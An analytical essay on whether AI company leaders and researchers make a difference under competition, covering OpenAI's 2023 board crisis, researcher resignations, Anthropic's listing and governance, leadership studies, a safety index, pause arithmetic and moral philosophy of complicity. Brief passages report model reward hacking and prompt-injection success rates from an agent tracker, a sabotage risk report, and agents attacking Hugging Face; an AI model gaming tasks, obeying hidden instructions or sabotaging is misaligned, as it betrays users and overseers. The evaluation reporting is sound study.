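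The board kept its legal powers but gave way because OpenAI's value lay largely in people who could all leave for a richer company. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission, since it made the staff's threat to leave much more credible. If the directors had held out, they might have controlled an almost empty company while the same people built similar models at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them.

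It is less clear that the directors lost their seats for being cautious. Toner said the board fired Altman over a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy, and Nadella suggested that jealousy or poor communication might have played a part.

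Safety was at least indirectly a factor in Altman's firing. He had told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the reporter Keach Hagey. However, OpenAI's March 2024 summary of an outside law firm's review attributed the firing to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The new board, which had commissioned the review, never published it in full.

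The directors also made mistakes that had nothing to do with competition. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had relied on second-hand accounts from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, without checking them. A board that had checked its evidence and explained its decision to the staff might have won. So the crisis is good evidence that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive isn't enough to control an AI company, but much weaker evidence that competition removes cautious people in particular.

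Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, another AI developer. He stayed in the industry, and his departure added a competitor to it.

### The resignations of Coxon and Benton

Some people leave voluntarily. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

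Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. That makes his sincerity easier to believe, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead.

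Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish newspaper report, carried Coxon's thread at length. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't taken the risks to heart. He thought people at Anthropic understand the risks well but feel they have to build the technology themselves because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, though he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

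Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before he explained his decision, on 11 September, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Many safety researchers, according to Benton, feel they may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but that if they stop, "less conscientious people take their place". He chose to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and hoped that outside checks would change the companies' incentives. He thought that even holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win.

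Resignations like these can make a company less cautious. Suppose 30 people in a team of 100 would object to a dangerous release. Ten of them resign, and only one of their ten replacements would object. The team now has 21 objectors. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and that they would have complained most effectively if they had stayed.

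But a resignation can also discourage a company from being careless, if the person is hard to replace or others might follow. Coxon helped make models more capable, so his exit took a skilled worker out of the race, at least until Anthropic replaced him. Benton worked on safety, so his exit didn't slow Anthropic's development of models and left fewer people there to make them safe. His move helps overall only if he can do more good from outside, which is possible because an evaluator can examine several companies.

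One resignation does little harm to a company of that size, and Coxon accepted that his own wouldn't slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. OpenAI's staff had far more influence in 2023 because they threatened to leave together, made a specific demand, and had jobs waiting. Researchers who wanted more caution could try the same thing, but they would find it harder to recruit colleagues. OpenAI's staff were protecting the value of their shares, whereas these researchers would be putting theirs at risk.

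### Anthropic on the stock market

Anthropic's employees have had much more to lose since 19 November 2026, when the company became the first frontier developer to list its shares. The listing made thousands of them millionaires on paper. Anthropic sold the shares at $83, and they closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. The seven founders own about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price.

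Owning shares could make employees more or less independent. Someone who can sell shares worth millions can afford to resign or speak out, while someone still waiting for most of their shares has a strong reason to stay and to hope that nothing lowers the price, including a long pause in training.

Anthropic has legal protections against pressure from shareholders. It is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. But only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The law therefore lets Anthropic's directors put safety ahead of profit, but the public can't use it to make them do so.

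The Long-Term Benefit Trust is potentially stronger. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect or remove a majority of its directors, though they don't run the company day to day. The founders also hold special shares with 50.1% of all votes, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026), so outside investors can't outvote the founders if the founders vote together. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies, outside investors would need the support of at least some founders to use it.

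These arrangements make it hard for shareholders to replace a leader who slows down, so the third premise is weaker for this company. They also make the company's conduct depend more on the character of seven founders and a few trustees. But customers can still leave, and investors can still refuse to fund the next round of computing.

The trust has roughly the power that OpenAI's board had in 2023, and a mass walkout could defeat it in the same way. But it would be much more expensive for a rival to hire Anthropic's staff. At the end of the first day, the two valuations were about $500 billion apart, and much of that difference was shares that employees would lose by leaving. A rival would have to match the value of those shares, unless the dispute had already made them worth much less.

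## Whether it matters who runs a company

Under Anthropic's voting rules, seven founders and a few trustees decide much of what the company does. If the irrelevance claim is true, it makes little difference who they are, because competition would push anyone in their place towards much the same outcome.

"The outcome" includes both how fast the industry develops AI and how carefully each company builds its own models. The speed depends on chips, capital, ideas and the work of all developers. If one company slows down, its rivals can make up some of the lost progress, but they can't undo the tests it runs on its own models. So a leader might barely change when powerful AI arrives and still have a large effect on how safe their own company's version is.

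### Studies of leaders outside AI

Economists try to separate the effects of leaders from those of their organisations by studying what happens when leaders change. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed just over 500 top managers who had each spent at least three years at two or more large American firms. If a manager who borrowed heavily at one firm also borrows heavily at the next, the habit probably belongs to the manager. They first accounted for lasting differences between the roughly 600 firms, for the year, and for circumstances such as size and cash flow, then measured how much of the remaining variation was tied to individual managers.

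On average, adding the managers explained about four more percentage points of the variation in what firms did. The increase was five points for spending on research and development and 11 for acquisitions. Even a small increase can be a large share of what the other factors leave unexplained. For capital spending, those factors explained 91% of the variation, and managers accounted for more than half of the rest. A manager in the top quarter raised a firm's return on assets by about three percentage points, and one in the bottom quarter lowered it by about as much.

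Boards choose managers, which weakens this evidence. A board that wants to cut research may hire someone known for cutting it, and Bertrand and Schoar say they aren't estimating a causal effect. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) looked at chief executives who left for reasons unconnected with the firm's situation, and found that policies changed no more than usual afterwards. Policies changed more than usual after other departures, which suggests that boards often replace the leader when they already want a new direction. If AI investors and directors want speed, they may pick a leader who wants it too, and the pressure for speed would then have determined what kind of person runs the company.

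Other studies find larger effects. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2024) used the stock market's reaction to chief executives' deaths and concluded that many of them had been reducing their firms' value. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) studied what happens when a chief executive goes into hospital, using data on nearly 13,000 small and medium-sized Danish firms, according to INSEAD (2020). Profitability and investment depended on the chief executive but not in the same way on other senior managers. The effect was larger in growing firms and in industries that rely on skilled staff, and AI developers fit both descriptions well. But the study measured the effect of a chief executive's absence, so it doesn't show whether another healthy person would run the firm differently.

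Jones and Olken (2005) used something closer to a natural experiment in *Do Leaders Matter?* They compared economic growth in the five years before and the five years after each of 57 national leaders died in office from illness or accident. Because a successor could be better or worse, they looked for unusually large changes in either direction.

In these countries, growth in a single year has a standard deviation of about six percentage points. Chance alone would therefore give the difference between two five-year averages a variance of 2 × 6²/5, or 14.4. The variance around the leaders' deaths was 31% higher, an excess of about 4.5. Two unrelated leaders each contribute half of that excess, so the variance due to one leader is about 2.2, and the standard deviation is about 1.5 points. A leader one standard deviation better than average therefore adds about 1.5 points of growth a year,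 which would make a country 16% richer after a decade.

The effect was larger in autocracies, at 2.1 points, and Jones and Olken detected none in democracies. Among autocracies, it was strongest where no party or legislature constrained the leader.

Neither of the two main studies transfers directly to AI. They measure profits, spending and growth, not danger to outsiders. Bertrand and Schoar's method also can't measure the effect of a founder who has run only one company. Most importantly, both studies measure a leader's effect only on his or her own company or country. When growth slowed in Mao's China, no rival country made up China's lost growth, but a rival AI company may well build what a slower one doesn't.

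It is also unclear whether an AI chief executive is more like an autocrat or a democrat. Founders with special voting shares face few checks inside the company, but unlike a dictator, they could lose their position to a competitor by falling three months behind. *Managerial Style and Attention*, by Dessein and Santos, still gives one reason to expect that who runs an AI company has large effects. In its model, managers in complex environments concentrate on what they already understand, which magnifies small differences in expertise. A chief executive who came from safety research might notice problems that one who came from sales would miss. Nobody has tested this theoretical prediction on AI companies.

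### How the developers compare

Comparing companies that face similar pressure is a more direct test. For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. Grades run from F (0) to A+ (4.3). In the table, "existential safety" means how well prepared a company is to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

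| Developer | Score | Overall | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C− | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Some of this spread comes from circumstances, such as the different laws and customs of disclosure that the Chinese companies work under. The five American developers make a fairer comparison because they compete for much the same customers, researchers and capital. Their scores still run from 2.66 to 0.65, a gap of two letter grades. Competition alone would not easily explain a gap that wide.

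The companies differ least on existential safety, where the stakes are highest and none got better than a D+. In an interview carried by Magzter, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed the low grades in the previous edition on "a race to the bottom" in which companies lack incentives to put safety first. That may explain why even the best grades are poor, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic and xAI are so far apart. The gap between them counts against the claim that it doesn't matter who runs a company, though the poor grades even at the top fit the claim that good leadership isn't enough.

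At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei called Anthropic's split from OpenAI almost a "side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running an AI company. After more than five years, the two companies' scores differ by only 0.38 points, and both had a C+ in the previous edition. This similarity fits the irrelevance claim, but it also fits Amodei's hope that rivals copy Anthropic's practices. Distinguishing the two explanations requires looking at who adopted a practice first and why the others followed.

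The index also contains evidence that it doesn't matter who runs a company. Since the winter edition, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh, though Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk were in charge throughout. xAI also failed, for the first time, to return the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, which probably contributed to its fall. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have very different leaders, but according to the institute all four have weakened promises to pause development and reversed earlier bans on military use.

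The reviewers based these grades mainly on what companies choose to publish, which they couldn't verify, so they found it hard to tell poor practice from poor disclosure. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators, and not every reviewer graded every area. Their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the seven disagreed. The evidence stops on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The institute also isn't neutral, since two of its ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

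Some developers also publish risk reports, which set out how dangerous they think their models are and why they consider them safe enough to use. In its "Pilot Sabotage Risk Report" (2025), Anthropic judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of its models acting on their own in ways that led to catastrophe, and METR reviewed the reasoning. Mowshowitz finds that the reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and occasionally Google often reveal things that are embarrassing or alarming for the company. This is good evidence of candour, but it makes the reports hard to use for ranking companies, because a frank company can look worse than one that says little.

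He also doubts that a law requiring such reports could stop a company from gaming them. He says Anthropic has already written one framework to satisfy California's AI law and kept another for its real decisions.

Tests of the models themselves don't depend on a company's frankness. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that the startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026 to measure how models behave as autonomous agents. One test covered reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two Anthropic models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another test hid malicious instructions in material that the model had to read. Attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and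 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia.

Google therefore came near the bottom on one measure and top on the other, although with different models. Like the narrow traits that Doris describes in people, a company's care may be reliable in one area and missing in the next. (Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so OpenAI's first place deserves a second look.)

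### The race to the top

Amodei argues that the odds of an AI disaster depend on how developers build and handle their models, and are not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how well the developer tested them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can see what is happening inside it, and whether the company will hold it back if something looks wrong. He adds that carefully built AI will probably be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

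Even if the risk depends entirely on the builders' choices, it might not matter who is in charge, because competition could force anyone in that position to make the same choices. Amodei therefore needs a way for a careful company to change its rivals' choices. He calls it the *race to the top*, meaning competition in which one firm's safety practices push others to match them.

A responsible company is supposed to influence the rest of the industry in several ways. Rivals can adopt safety methods that it publishes. Its risk reports help the public judge the whole industry. Customers and journalists may start asking other companies for the same precautions. The most specific way is through recruitment. Amodei says that when candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies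 almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Mowshowitz likes this but sees how it could mislead. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its favourite practices, so a rival may overestimate how much recruits care about those practices. Competition for recruits can also reward speed, since many researchers want to work on the most capable models.

To estimate roughly how much the race to the top has to achieve, suppose four developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a more careful group of people could run a company with a 5% chance of causing one.

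| | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Four developers at 10% | 34% |
| The careful group takes over one of the four | 31% |
| The careful group starts a fifth company instead | 38% |
| It does, and the four rivals improve to 8.8% | 34% |
| It does, and the four rivals improve to 5% | 23% |

Putting better people in charge of an existing company helps even if nobody copies them. Starting a new company makes things worse unless it changes the others. To break even, it has to persuade each rival to cut its risk by about an eighth. If the extra competition first made the rivals hurry and raised their risk to 12%, they would then have to cut it by more than a quarter. The numbers are invented, but they show why Anthropic's founders need the race to the top more than someone who inherits a company does. (A newcomer that drove out a careless rival would count as a takeover.)

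### Which practices have spread

The best-known example is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which safeguards it requires before training or releasing more capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in February 2025. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies all followed within a few months, which is true of OpenAI but not of the other three.

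Anthropic wasn't the only influence. The organisation now called METR had helped to develop the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs that month, and the deadline explains the timing better than competition for recruits does. The Future of Life Institute likewise notes that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. But Z.ai, which signed the Seoul promise under its former name, Zhipu, still had not published a framework by mid-2026.

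Defenders of the race to the top can answer that governments find it easier to ask for something that a company has already shown to be workable. That seems plausible, and it would make Anthropic's example more valuable than the recruitment story suggests. But it also means that much of the example's influence came through governments, and that a company could ignore the example if no government pressed it to follow.

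Published research has spread with less help. In October 2023, Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity" used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break down a small model's internal activity into parts that people could interpret. Within a year, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published work applying it to larger models. Another research group had independently published the same idea a few weeks before Anthropic, so it would probably have spread anyway, perhaps more slowly. Methods like this are also the easiest thing for a rival to copy, because it can use them without giving up a release.

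When a practice is harder to copy, the promise to adopt it can spread much faster than the practice itself. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. Mowshowitz calls it an excellent commitment but writes that neither company is providing the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

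The trend in openness overall looks worse. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score in an academic index of AI companies' disclosures fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of 2023. The researchers changed the criteria and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14, so these changes may explain part of the fall. Still, IBM scored 95, and the frontier developers have shown little sign of competing to match it. IBM isn't one of their main competitors, and few researchers choose between it and OpenAI.

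### Leading the race and setting its standards

Amodei concedes that his two aims conflict, because a company does more to improve how others behave when it leads, but leading also speeds up the field. In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz emphasizes this point because it means Anthropic could set an example from second or joint first place without pushing the frontier forward itself.

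The history of safety frameworks supports Mowshowitz's view. When Anthropic published its framework in 2023, it was much smaller than OpenAI and its models were behind GPT-4, yet OpenAI published its own within three months. Amodei could reply that a company far behind would lose the recruits and customers who give it influence, and couldn't study the dangers of the most capable models. That is a good reason to stay close to the front but a weaker reason to be first, and nobody has measured how much influence a company loses by being second.

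Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic's "top" is itself "woefully inadequate". He thinks Amodei has to believe that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social effects, but he doubts that the same approach will work for systems much more capable than people. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, has admitted that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His admission and the D+ for existential safety both give Mowshowitz's doubt some support.

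A partial improvement can still be worth having if risk falls steadily with effort, because every precaution that rivals copy then lowers the risk, as in the table of invented numbers. But if safety depends on solving a problem that nobody has solved, the most careful company could fail as badly as the most careless one. Extra testing would then help only if it led someone to stop, and Anthropic would be doing harm by speeding up the race, with little benefit in return.

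Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely, and he has shown at least some willingness to delay training. Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks he would notice in time. The promise is hard to judge from outside, because a leader with a large company to protect has strong reasons to find the evidence inconclusive. If Mowshowitz is right about the science, though, a leader's readiness to stop matters more than any of the practices the index grades.

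## "If we don't build it, someone else will"

A leader who is ready to stop still has to ask what stopping would achieve. The fourth premise is that one developer slowing down alone has little effect on what the industry builds or when. People use this premise both to predict what the industry will do and to excuse their own part in it. The prediction could be right even if the excuse is bad.

### How much time a pause buys

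Suppose the leading developer is about to reach some new level of capability, and the next developer will reach it *L* later. If the leader pauses for a time *T*, it gets there *T* late. The frontier advances as soon as either of them arrives, so the pause delays it by the smaller of the two:

delay = min(*T*, *L*)

If the next developer is two weeks behind, a six-week pause by the leader delays the technology by two weeks and leaves the leader four weeks behind. If the next developer is two months behind, the same pause delays the technology by the full six weeks, and the leader is still nearly three weeks ahead. A leader that thinks these two gaps equally likely should expect a delay of four weeks. Pausing for longer than the lead, *L*, adds no further delay, so with a two-month lead even a year's pause delays the technology by only two months.

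A follower's pause doesn't directly delay the frontier, because the follower wasn't going to get there first. But it can delay the frontier if others pause too. In the next table, the second developer is two weeks behind the leader and the third is three months behind.

| Who pauses for six weeks | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|
| Only the leader | 2 weeks |
| Only the second developer | None |
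| Both | 6 weeks |

The second developer's pause achieves nothing by itself but adds four weeks if the leader also pauses. So a developer's replaceability depends on what the others do.

The formula also assumes that rivals carry on at their usual speed. If they move at *v* times that speed during the pause, the next developer catches up after *L*/*v*, and the delay is the smaller of *T* and *L*/*v*. Rivals save time by copying the leader's methods, and just knowing that something works spares them some dead ends. If a third of the next developer's progress comes from copying, and the pause cuts that off, a two-week gap takes three weeks to close. (In practice rivals would go on learning from the leader's earlier releases for a while.)

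Rivals could also speed up if they see a chance to take the lead and can use it to raise money. A developer two months behind would catch up in just under six weeks if it worked at one and a half times its usual speed. If it kept up that speed, later advances could arrive sooner than if nobody had paused. In Gan's model of three labs, the rivals partly slow down when one lab does, but the model doesn't establish whether real companies would. The pauses of 2026 have only begun to provide evidence.

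The formula includes the number of weeks but not how people use them. A follower's pause might make its own model safer, and any safety methods it published would be available to the leader. The pause would also widen the leader's lead, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead. With enmity at 0.5, if a follower fell from 0.1 behind to 0.2 behind, the leader could double its safety from 0.2 to 0.4, which would lower the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%.

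In his September essay, Amodei argues that the value of extra time depends on what there is to study. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares safety research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he believes another year or two before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, two weeks gained now may be worth more than two months gained in 2023. But two weeks is a small part of the year or two he is asking for.

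### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic's decision to hold back its first model is a historical test of this argument. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, that the company finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had roughly 50 employees. Claude was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen before. He decided to keep testing it internally instead of releasing it, and about three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, according to NDTV.

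On a podcast in February 2026, Amodei again said Anthropic hadn't wanted to "kick off an arms race", which could have pushed competitors to ship powerful models without adequate safeguards (Tech Newsday, *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, 2026).

OpenAI launched a similar product while Anthropic was still holding Claude back, so by the formula Anthropic's restraint delayed the public race by about three months. The real delay may have been shorter, because a chatbot from a little-known startup might not have caused the same excitement. Google was also keeping a chatbot from the public in 2022, but neither company's caution mattered much once OpenAI went ahead.

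Anthropic withheld Claude to prevent a race, but OpenAI may have felt pressure to compete even during those months. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" (The Atlantic, 2023) that OpenAI's leaders rushed to release ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If the report is right, Anthropic's work on Claude helped start the race.

The case is a weaker test of pauses in development, because Anthropic withheld a product but kept improving its models. It also may not have had the most capable model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, the same day Anthropic released Claude. So OpenAI held back its best model for about seven months, and during that time it started a race by releasing a weaker one.

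Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. It also convinced many people who worry about AI safety that the company would put safety ahead of money, and that reputation is useful in competing for researchers. The loss didn't ruin the company, which the stock market valued at more than a trillion dollars four years later. Amodei told Perrigo he suspected it had been the right thing to do, but it was "not totally clear-cut". One reason for doubt is that ChatGPT alerted regulators to dangers Amodei had been warning about for years.

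On this evidence, "someone else will" was a good prediction about the release of a chatbot, because several companies could build one and at least one was willing to release it first. The prediction is less reliable for a model that only one developer can build for the next few months.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote the classic discussion of whether such a prediction, if correct, excuses anyone. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, he imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. George is in poor health, and his wife supports the family with a job that is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist says that the laboratory will carry on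 without George, and that the job will otherwise go to someone without scruples who will pursue the research more zealously.

If the older man is right, George's refusal makes things worse. Some AI leaders defend their work with the same claim. In September, Amodei wrote that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

Under utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, George should accept. Williams thinks this answer is wrong and comes from a mistaken idea of responsibility. On the utilitarian view, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so if George refuses, he is responsible for any deadlier weapons the other chemist develops. But the other chemist would be carrying out his own plans, and Williams argues that it is misleading to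 describe his work as something George brings about through him.

Williams then turns to *integrity*, by which he means the unity of people's actions with the convictions they have built their lives around. A utilitarian has to count George's opposition to these weapons as one satisfaction among many, and to expect George to give it up whenever other people's plans change the totals enough. Williams calls this demand absurd. Someone who complied would become a channel for everyone else's projects, and his actions would no longer come from his own convictions.

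Williams doesn't think integrity always outweighs consequences. In his companion example, soldiers are about to shoot 20 prisoners, and a traveller called Jim can save 19 of them by shooting one himself. He supposes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot. A researcher with an offer from a frontier developer therefore has to work out which of the two she resembles. The possible harm from AI is far greater than anything in either example, which makes her more like Jim. But Jim can see the people he would save and knows what will happen to them, while she would be guessing how much her presence lowers the risk.

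Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would say that George is just being squeamish, and that strangers will suffer because he refuses to take part. Williams replies that this treats George's reluctance as an unpleasant feeling, when it expresses his judgement that the work is wrong. Calling him squeamish doesn't show that this judgement is mistaken.

Elizabeth Ashford gives a better answer in "Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality" (2000). She argues that under any plausible morality, people must sometimes set aside their deepest commitments in an emergency, and that the world is full of emergencies. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone can hardly deny that this is an emergency. And many safety researchers join frontier developers because preventing an AI catastrophe is the commitment they have built their lives around. For them, taking the job expresses their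 integrity, so Williams's argument gives them little reason to refuse.

A consequentialist can also doubt the facts. Everything George knows about the other candidate comes from a man who wants him to take the job. Likewise, the company recruiting a researcher may be the one telling her how reckless the other laboratories are. Williams admits that examples like his arbitrarily limit the options. In real life, the researcher could work for an outside evaluator or a government.

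Williams sets aside the example George's refusal would set for others, because George isn't a public figure. But a public refusal by a chief executive or a famous researcher might persuade other people to refuse. This makes the excuse weaker for the people with the most influence, even on a purely consequentialist view.

### Acts that seem to make no difference

George's refusal would have a clear effect, but a researcher joining a company with thousands of employees will more often think her choice has none. Jonathan Glover discussed both this excuse and the one that someone else will do it anyway in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, although no bandit has taken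 enough from any villager for that villager to notice.

Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, however small. A researcher who helps to bring a dangerous model forward by an hour can't ignore that hour because nobody would notice it. But Glover's principle applies to harms that add up. If another bandit would take every bean the first one left, the villagers would be just as hungry whether or not the first one stole. A researcher whose job would go straight to someone equally capable is closer to that case.

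In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit listed five "mistakes in moral mathematics". One is to credit or blame people for equal shares of a joint result. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) gives a version of Parfit's example in which five people together save 25 lives, though four would have been enough. If each person gets credit for five lives, the fifth would be right to stay and help rather than leave to save one other person who will otherwise die. That is plainly wrong, because the other four would have saved the 25 without her. So a safety researcher shouldn't estimate how much good she does at a company by dividing its achievements by its number of staff.

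Another mistake Parfit identifies is considering only the effects of a single act. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shot made a difference, but Parfit says that both people acted wrongly, because together they killed him. He looks for the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the table of six-week pauses, the leader and the second developer are that group for the extra four weeks. If a company could replace any one member of a team of ten but not all ten at once, each member belongs to such a group.

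Kagan doubts that this tells the individual what to do. Even if the group has a duty to act differently, it isn't clear that each member inherits that duty, or what she should do if it conflicts with her individual duties. If a researcher knows that the other nine will stay, quitting by herself might sacrifice good safety work for nothing.

His own answer relies on small chances of large effects. If a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25, most customers who buy a chicken make no difference, but one in 25 triggers the order. Someone who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, so the expected harm is the suffering of one chicken. More generally, if *n* people's purchases together do harm *B* and good *g*, each purchase has an expected harm of *B*/*n* and expected benefit of *g*/*n*. If *B* is greater than *g*, each person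 should refrain, even though most purchases change nothing.

The same reasoning can apply to hiring. Suppose every 20 researchers who join a developer allow it to start a project that brings its next model forward by ten weeks. A new researcher has a 1 in 20 chance of being the one who completes a group of 20, so on average a year of her work brings the model forward by half a week.

She would have this effect only if nobody else took the job. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) rejects arguments like Kagan's. According to Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, one of Budolfson's objections is that if one car trip pushes emissions past a dangerous threshold, someone else's trip would otherwise have done so a moment later. Similarly, if the researcher says no, the company will soon complete its team with another candidate.

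Being replaceable reduces the effect of her refusal but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. If the job would stay empty for a month and her replacement would be 90% as productive, the company loses about 17.5% of a year of her work, which delays the model by about 15 hours. If the company would need six months to find someone half as productive, her refusal delays the model by more than two and a half days. The effect on the race also depends on where the replacement comes from. If he leaves a rival developer, the rival slows down a little, but if he leaves a university, the race gains a researcher.

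The same discount applies to the good she would do. If she joins a safety team that could easily have hired someone else, she can claim only the difference between her work and the other candidate's. People who say they are replaceable when asked about the harm, but take full credit for their safety work, are using two standards. Amodei avoids this by saying that many developers could build powerful AI but that it matters enormously how they build it. His position is consistent, but it requires Anthropic to be easy to replace as a builder of powerful AI and hard to replace in how it builds it.

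Julia Nefsky (2023) argues in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* that an act can help to bring about a result without being what makes the difference. She uses another of Parfit's examples, in which 10,000 men are suffering from thirst in a desert and 10,000 people each have a pint of water to add to a cart. The drivers will share the water among the men. One pint gives each man only an extra drop, which he won't feel, but each person still seems to have a good reason to add theirs. Roughly, Nefsky thinks an act helps if the result might fail to come about partly because too few people act that way.

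Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, points out that people sometimes see their vote as real progress towards their candidate's victory without imagining that it will decide the election. A researcher who turns down a job at a frontier developer could see her refusal as progress towards a slowdown in the same way. Her refusal helps if the industry might keep its pace partly because too few researchers refuse, but not if the companies could replace everyone who might realistically refuse.

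Nefsky doesn't think expressing solidarity is enough of a reason to add water. If the point were to show concern for the thirsty men, holding up a banner would do just as well. Similarly, someone who only wanted to express opposition to the race could take the job and speak out. Evan Hubinger did something close to this when he agreed with Jacob Coxon about the danger and stayed at Anthropic. Whether leaving is better than staying and speaking out depends on how leaving affects the race.

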